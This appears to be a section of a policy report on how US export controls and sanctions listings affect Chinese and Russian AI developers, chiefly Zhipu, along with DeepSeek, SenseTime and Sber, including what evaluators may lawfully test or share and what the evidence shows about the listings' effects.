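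The rule was in force for six weeks. The department suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. On 9 November 2026, the department extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule will return after that date unless the department acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The department appears to have taken no further action by early December, though Trump and Xi could extend the truce at their Miami meeting.

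Lawyers give inconsistent advice about what exporters must do during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says the new duty to investigate unclear ownership still applies. This looks doubtful, because the official notice suspends the rule's changes to the part of the regulations that contains the new warning sign. Older know-your-customer guidance remains in force, and an exporter who ignores obvious signs that goods are going to Zhipu can still be punished.

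### Testing, advising and sharing tools with a listed developer

A Western evaluator can usually test a model from a developer on the Entity List, such as Zhipu. The list restricts what people send to Zhipu, not what they receive from it. A laboratory in California that downloads GLM-5.4 and runs it on its own computers sends nothing to Zhipu. The laboratory can also publish the results.

The laboratory has to be more careful with its tools. If it emails Zhipu 500 unpublished hacking tasks it has written, so that Zhipu's engineers can find weaknesses in their model, it is exporting American software and technology to a listed company. That requires a licence, which officials would probably refuse. The same could apply to an unpublished report that explains in technical detail how to repair the model's safeguards, or to a technical conversation, because speech counts as a way of transferring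 technology under the rules. Test questions sent through Zhipu's online service can raise the same problem if they contain unpublished code.

The Entity List does not restrict services as such, so an American consultant can explain published testing methods to Zhipu's staff and charge for it. But separate rules forbid Americans from supporting certain weapons programmes and military intelligence users, even if they transfer no technology.

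The export regulations do not cover published information. Information or software normally counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, as with a paper on an open website or code in a public repository. If the laboratory posts its 500 tasks publicly, Zhipu can download them like anyone else. A file that the laboratory sends only to approved applicants would not count as published. But publishing the tasks can spoil them as a test, and some may help criminals.

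Since 2022 the Commerce Department has allowed companies to share certain less sensitive technology and software with parties on the Entity List when they are developing a technical standard that they intend to publish. American and Chinese engineers could use this exclusion to discuss a common method for measuring how well models resist misuse. It would not cover a private session to repair GLM, even if the participants called it a standards meeting.

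The American restriction depends more on where a tool came from than on the sender's nationality. A British evaluator that sends Zhipu a program written in London is generally outside the American rules unless American content makes up more than a quarter of the program's value, though it must still check British export controls. If the evaluator sends a program written in California, the American restriction applies even when the program is sent from London.

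A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An evaluator can run GLM on such chips for its own test. Before giving Zhipu's engineers an account on the same machines to repeat the test, it should find out whether the data centre needs a licence.

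Asset-freezing sanctions are much stricter. Without permission from the Treasury, Americans may not provide services to Sber or receive services from it, even for free, so an American evaluator could not advise the GigaChat team or open an account to test the model. American sanctions law exempts existing information materials, such as books and films. This exemption protects a published report about GigaChat, but it is less clear whether it covers downloading the model's weights. An evaluator should get written legal advice before downloading them. Government testers have more freedom, because the sanctions on Russia exempt official US government business.

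European rules are worded differently but have a similar effect on evaluators. The EU separately forbids providing IT consultancy, or technical testing and analysis, to companies established in Russia, and Britain also restricts IT consultancy for Russian customers. A contract to test GigaChat for Sber would therefore be risky even if Sber paid nothing.

| Activity | Zhipu (Entity List) | Sber, for an American (SDN list) |
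|---|---|---|
| Test downloaded weights | Allowed | Unclear; take legal advice |
| Test through the developer's service | Usually allowed, without unpublished code in the questions | Forbidden without a licence |
| Publish the results | Allowed | Allowed |
| Explain published methods to the developer | Usually allowed | Forbidden without a licence |
| Send an unpublished American tool or technical report | Needs a licence, which officials will probably refuse | Forbidden without a licence |
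| Work together on a public standard | Allowed for some technology | Take legal advice |
| Lend computing power | May need a licence | Forbidden without a licence |

The Pentagon's list and the investment ban hardly restrict evaluators. An American auditor may test a SenseTime model but may not accept SenseTime shares as payment. A firm that sells software to the Pentagon would need to keep Alibaba's Qwen out of that software from 2027, but it could still test Qwen for another customer.

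The rules are most awkward when an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw in a listed developer's model and wants to tell the developer privately. The Commerce Department has faced this problem with Huawei, whose entry has contained a narrow exception since 2020. It lets researchers report security flaws to the company when this helps keep existing networks safe. Zhipu's entry has no such exception. Adding one would require a unanimous vote, and some departments might object that repairing GLM would help a company they accuse of serving the Chinese military. The departments could limit the exception to flaws in models that Zhipu has already released, where the people at risk include GLM's American users.

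## What sanctions listings have changed in practice

In its almost two years on the Entity List, Zhipu has sold shares to the public, multiplied its revenue and released some of the strongest open-weight models. This record alone does not show that the listing failed, because a listing can have several aims and a company's revenue is a poor measure of most of them.

| Aim | What would suggest success | What could mislead |
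|---|---|---|
| Deny hardware and software | The developer trains less, or later, than similar unlisted developers | New models, which it may have trained on old or rented chips |
| Raise costs | It pays more for the same computing | A larger loss, which may come from expansion |
| Deter investors and customers | Named investors or buyers withdraw because of the listing | A rising share price |
| Warn others | Suppliers or other governments treat the developer, or similar ones, more cautiously | Caution that began before the listing |
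| Obtain disclosure or safer conduct | New test results, audits or policies in response to the listing | Documents that the developer would have published anyway |

The Commerce Department listed Zhipu for helping China's military, not for having unsafe models, so it would be unfair to call the listing a failure just because Zhipu still has no public safety framework. The last row is there because a regulator that cannot get answers from a developer may be tempted to ask for a listing instead.

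### Zhipu since January 2025

Zhang (2025), in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*, reported that Zhipu first responded to the listing by claiming that it had all the core technology it needed and expected no significant effect on its business. The listing is strict, however, because it carries a "Footnote 4" label, which extends the licence requirement to some products made outside the United States, as Geopolitechs notes.

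In a December 2025 filing on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong exchange's document website, Zhipu stated that its sanctions listing had done it no material harm because it had not relied on any item covered by the US export rules between the start of 2022 and June 2025. Its directors expected no material harm in the near future either, provided the restrictions did not expand. The restrictions have since expanded with the November 2026 rule on renting out advanced chips, which affects data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

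The table shows Zhipu's finances before and after the listing. The first-half 2026 figures come from Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* and the full-year 2025 figures from Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers.

| Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Research and development |
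|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | RMB312 million | 56% | RMB2,195 million |
| 2025 | RMB724 million | 41% | RMB3,180 million |
| First half of 2024 | RMB45 million | 49% | RMB859 million |
| First half of 2025 | RMB191 million | 50% | RMB1,595 million |
| First half of 2026 | RMB954 million | 26% | RMB2,130 million |

Zhipu lost RMB2.07 billion in the first half of 2026, slightly less than a year earlier. Its revenue was about 30 percent below analysts' average forecast, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026). Sales then seem to have accelerated. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) puts annual recurring revenue at $1.6 billion in August, a figure that projects recent sales over a whole year.

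Investors were still willing to buy Zhipu's shares after its sanctions listing. The company sold 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 each in January 2026, raising about HK$4.3 billion. By the end of August the price was HK$1,195, about ten times the offer price but 60 percent below its June peak. American funds may have stayed away from Zhipu's earlier funding rounds, but the sanctions listing would not be the only explanation, because a separate US rule had restricted many private American investments in Chinese AI developers since 2 January 2025, two weeks before that listing.

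Zhipu also kept selling to foreign customers. Its South-East Asian sales of models that run on the customer's own computers rose from RMB1.1 million in all of 2024 to RMB17.9 million in the first half of 2025. These amounts are small, and the buyers were in Malaysia and Singapore, where the Entity List does not stop anyone from buying a Chinese model. Zhipu is now looking for partnerships with global cloud companies. A contract between Zhipu itself and a large American cloud company would be better evidence that the listing had not put customers off.

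Zhipu reports real difficulty with computing. According to Ekonomim, the company said limited computing power and the high cost of running its models had slowed its move to cloud services, and admitted that shortages at busy times had affected customers. It improved GLM-5.3's coding through later training, without building a new base model. That may be good engineering, but a shortage of chips could also explain it.

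Zhipu has been moving to Chinese hardware. In January 2026 it announced that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei chips. In August it released GLM-5.3-Flash, which it said it had tested entirely on Chinese-made chips, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). Testing takes far less computing than training, so the model may have been trained on other chips.

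American policy probably caused the shortage, but the listing may not have. TechCentral pointed out in January 2025 that earlier export bans already kept the most advanced Nvidia chips from Zhipu. Those bans cover Chinese buyers in general, so Zhipu still could not order the best American chips if the Commerce Department took it off the Entity List.

### How to test Zhipu's claim

Taken literally, the claim that Zhipu relied on no controlled item is hard to believe. The export rules cover ordinary American software and computers as well as advanced chips, and Zhipu had 657 people in research and development. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) also report in *GLM-130B* that they trained the model between May and July 2022 on 96 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips. Zhipu's filing describes GLM-130B as its own model, and the claim covers those months.

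Zhipu could answer that another organisation owned the servers. If "rely" means buying items that the company could not do without, the claim may be true, because a developer can rent computing power without owning any chips. Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company* reports that Zhipu's capital spending fell by 83.8 percent in 2025 after it changed how it obtains computing power. Switching from buying chips to renting them would reduce capital spending in this way, but many companies that are not on a sanctions list also rent for ordinary financial reasons.

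The US and Chinese governments also disagree about whether Huawei's Ascend chips are controlled items. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that the chips probably fall under its rules, because Huawei likely designed or made them with American technology. If the department is right, Zhipu could train entirely on Huawei chips and still rely on controlled items.

The claim deserves some weight, because directors can be liable for false statements in a Hong Kong prospectus. They also had a reason to reassure people who were about to buy shares. The filing groups Zhipu's suppliers into types without naming them, so an investigator would need to ask for:

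- invoices giving the model and purchase date of each training chip;
- rental contracts that name the chips and the data centre;
- training logs, to compare with those invoices and contracts;
- letters in which suppliers refused an order or asked for a licence.

The refusals would be most useful because they could show what the listing itself prevented. A 2022 invoice for Nvidia chips would show only that the filing's wording was too broad.

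The logs would also help auditors check claims that a model was trained on Chinese chips. By the earlier estimate, training GLM-5 took about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. Nvidia H800 chips running at 35 percent of their peak speed would need about 5.5 million chip-hours. Huawei's Ascend 910B has a peak of roughly 320 trillion operations a second, about a third of the H800's, so it would need about 17 million chip-hours at the same efficiency. If Zhipu claimed to have trained GLM-5 on 910B chips but had paid for only 6 million chip-hours, an auditor should doubt the claim.

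### Why growth after a listing settles little

Zhipu's filing shows first-half revenue rising from RMB44.9 million in 2024 to RMB190.9 million in 2025. But the first half of 2024 was unusually weak, bringing in only 14 percent of that year's revenue. In the second half of 2025, revenue was 99 percent higher than a year earlier. Full-year revenue grew by 132 percent in 2025, compared with 151 percent in 2024. Growth therefore slowed slightly after the listing, as often happens when a company gets larger.

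The listing's effect on Zhipu's revenue depends on how much the company would have earned without it, which nobody can observe. If Zhipu would have earned RMB900 million in 2025, for example, the listing cost it RMB176 million in revenue, even though its sales more than doubled.

One way to estimate how a sanctioned company would have done without its sanctions listing is to look at a similar company that was not sanctioned. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that also sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, increased its revenue by 283 percent in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard. Zhipu's grew by 400 percent. This difference does not show that the sanctions listing helped Zhipu, because the two companies sell different products to different customers, and a comparison of two firms cannot separate the effect of a listing from the success of one popular model.

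Zhipu's costs show no sign of a sudden rise in computing prices in the months after the listing, at least for serving customers. It paid computing suppliers RMB8.5 million to serve customers in the first half of 2024 and RMB35.8 million in the first half of 2025, or 18.8 percent of revenue in each period. A price rise would be harder to see in training costs, most of which Zhipu includes in research spending.

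Zhipu's gross margin later fell from 50 to 26 percent, which its shift toward cloud services explains more simply than expensive chips do. Cloud services grew from 15 to 86.5 percent of revenue, and in early 2025 they made no gross profit. If the margins on Zhipu's two lines of business had stayed the same, this shift would have cut the overall margin to about 8 percent. It fell only to 26 percent, so cloud services must have become more profitable. Zhipu may have passed the cost of scarce computing on to customers, since Quartr's summary mentions an 83 percent increase in its API prices.

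### The DeepSeek listing that Washington withheld

DeepSeek makes similar models but is not on the list, because the Commerce Department withheld its listing to avoid friction with Beijing. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reports that a State Department official accused DeepSeek in 2025 of supporting China's military and trying to get American chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. But Jeffrey Kessler, the senior Commerce Department official for export controls, had sought since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. At least 75 of the companies whose listings were awaiting publication worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

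The department then added nobody to the list from October 2025 until 23 November 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. It added seven companies that day, all in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand and all named in Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. DeepSeek is not among them, and the department does not appear to have listed it by early December.

DeepSeek has not clearly done better than Zhipu, even though only Zhipu is listed. In CAISI's tests, both developers' models were about as capable as American ones released six to eight months earlier. This fits the view that a listing adds little to the general chip controls, which restrict both developers. It is weak evidence, though, because DeepSeek's suppliers may have been treating it as listed already.

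Suppliers sometimes act before a company is listed, as a government inquiry can warn them well in advance. The November additions included Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this. Gulf News reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put the company on its internal no-sell list the following month. That was 17 months before the listing.

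A US listing may also warn other governments. OpenSanctions, a database that combines official lists, shows Zhipu in a second dataset that appears to be Taiwan's export-control list. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so its export controls could matter as much as those of the US. The database entry does not show whether Taiwan followed the US decision or made its own.

### SenseTime, iFlytek, the Beijing Academy and Sber

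The Chinese AI companies iFlytek, which makes speech software, and SenseTime, which specialises in image recognition, have been on the Entity List since October 2019, when the Commerce Department accused them of helping to repress Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. iFlytek's revenue grew from RMB10.1 billion in 2019 to RMB18.3 billion in 2021, and it later turned to Huawei chips to train its language models. SenseTime's revenue grew from RMB3.0 billion to RMB4.7 billion over the same two years but had fallen to RMB3.4 billion by 2023. Chinese local governments were cutting their spending on surveillance systems by then, which probably explains the fall better than the four-year-old listing.

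A US investment ban affected who owned SenseTime more than how much money the company raised. SenseTime was about to sell shares in Hong Kong in December 2021 when the US Treasury put it on the investment-ban list. It postponed the sale, excluded American buyers and raised about $740 million before the end of the month, with Chinese state-backed funds among the main buyers.

Zhipu's last private funding round, which began just before its sanctions listing and ended four months after it, also raised most of its money from funds that had state managers or held mostly state money. Listings may push developers towards state investors, which would strengthen the ties that worry Washington. But Chinese governments were also investing heavily in AI companies that were not on any American list.

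The effect of the March 2025 listing on the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is harder to judge because the academy is a non-profit institute with few sales to track. It has continued to publish open models since then. To learn more about the effect, an assessor would need the academy's computing budget from before and after the listing.

Sber's profit fell under asset-freezing sanctions, from about 1.25 trillion roubles in 2021 to 270 billion in 2022, then recovered to a record 1.5 trillion in 2023. That year its chief executive, German Gref, acknowledged that graphics chips, which developers use to train AI, were the hardest hardware to replace. But Western countries had stopped selling advanced chips to anyone in Russia, so Sber would have struggled to buy them even if no government had sanctioned it. Sber still trained the GigaChat models and published some of the weights.

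### What statistical studies can add

A common way to estimate the effect of a policy is a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one:

**estimated effect = change in the listed group − change in the unlisted group**

The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the policy. This is hard to assume for the Entity List, because officials choose companies that are growing quickly or working with the military.

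*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, studied the American suppliers of Chinese companies that became subject to export controls. Those suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not cover. Their shares also lost about $130 billion in total value relative to the market. The study is good evidence that listings make suppliers cautious and that American companies bear part of the cost. It does not measure how much computing a listed AI developer lost, and share prices would not help measure the effect on Zhipu, whose shares did not trade until a year after its sanctions listing.

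*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patenting across fields of technology instead of companies. In fields that American restrictions affected, US patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent relative to other fields, depending on the statistical model. Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9 to 40 percent relative to Chinese applications at the European and world patent offices. The study also found that Chinese companies filed fewer patents in other foreign markets. If so, the comparison group was affected too, and the estimated decline in the United States may be too small. Patents are also a limited measure of work on language models, which developers often protect through secrecy.

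The withheld listings could allow a much better study. Researchers could compare DeepSeek and the more than 100 other companies on hold with companies that the same committee approved slightly earlier and the department did list. Both groups looked risky to the same officials, so differences in their later chip purchases or hiring would more likely come from the listing. The comparison would have to end in June 2026, when Reuters revealed the delay and suppliers learned some of the names. Researchers would also need the full list of companies, which the department has not published.

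### Safety disclosure and research contact

The listing led Zhipu to include a passage on the Entity List in its Hong Kong filing. The passage covers the company's use of controlled items and its lawyers' advice. This information concerns hardware and business risk, and does not help anyone judge how a GLM model behaves.

All three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. Only Zhipu was on the Entity List at the time, added less than four weeks earlier, so the listing may not be why it missed the deadline. Safety ratings show no clear effect of listing in either direction. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute rated Zhipu and Alibaba almost equally, using evidence from before the Pentagon listed Alibaba, and gave DeepSeek, which is on no list, a lower score.

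Contact between researchers, an earlier worry, has not stopped since the listings. The day after Zhipu's listing took effect, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted damage to business confidence and international cooperation. But Zhipu answered a survey by the American Future of Life Institute in 2026. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke about AI safety at the Beijing Academy's annual conference in June 2025, less than three months after the academy was listed.

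Other listings have caused companies to lose research partners. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ended a research partnership with iFlytek in early 2020, a few months after the company was listed, after reviewing the relationship. Human rights concerns, as well as export law, probably influenced the decision. In May 2019 the IEEE, a large engineering association, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers because Huawei had been added to the list. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified that the rules did not require the ban.

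Lost contact is difficult to count because an engineer who decides not to write to Zhipu leaves no record. A rough test would be to count the papers that listed developers write with American and European safety researchers before and after each listing, using unlisted developers as a comparison group. Researchers could also ask evaluators which projects their lawyers had stopped. Sber may be an early example of a developer changing partners, since it announced plans in 2025 for joint AI research with Chinese scientists.

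### The argument over more listings

Supporters of more listings argue the list works only if officials keep it up to date. The Straits Times quotes Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, as saying "you've got to keep whacking the moles". He believes the long pause probably let American technology reach adversaries. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, sees the pause as a sign that trade policy is overshadowing national security.

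Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision within 30 days on whether to blacklist Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several departments had wanted the company on the list for months, "but Commerce has the pen", according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026).

The counterargument is that a company's owners can register a new company faster than a committee can list it. The suspended Affiliates Rule was meant to address this problem. Some listings may also be too narrow. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that Megaspeed's entry lacks a footnote extending the restrictions to foreign-made items. The department answered that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is unlawful wherever they were made.

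The supporters' argument is strongest for obscure companies. An American supplier may not know that a small trading firm in Malaysia buys for someone else until the firm is listed. Every chip supplier already knows who DeepSeek is, so listing it would give them little new information, though it would widen the range of goods that need a licence.

The Chinese government objects that Washington overstretches national security, and Chinese scholars argue that the policy also backfires. Global Times quotes Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, as saying that listings have done little to slow Chinese technology and have pushed companies to rely less on the United States. Zhipu's move to Chinese chips supports his second point.

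But Zhipu also admits that it lacks computing power, so domestic supply has not yet replaced what American controls took away. Chinese chips may eventually fill the gap, in which case the restrictions will have given the United States some time but lost its chipmakers a market. An American official could reasonably accept that result if the next few years matter most, but it looks much worse if competition lasts for decades.

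Critics who fear losing contact with Chinese researchers argue that a listing makes evaluators and universities avoid a developer even when they could legally work with it. The MIT and IEEE cases show that this can happen. The usual reply, that most testing and published research remain lawful, does not help an evaluator who needs to report a dangerous flaw privately.

A government could reduce this harm without dropping the listing. When the Commerce Department adds an AI developer to its list, it could publish a short notice explaining which kinds of safety research remain lawful. The IEEE needed only a clarification to reverse its ban, and a university lawyer could probably approve a joint test of GLM more easily with such a notice.
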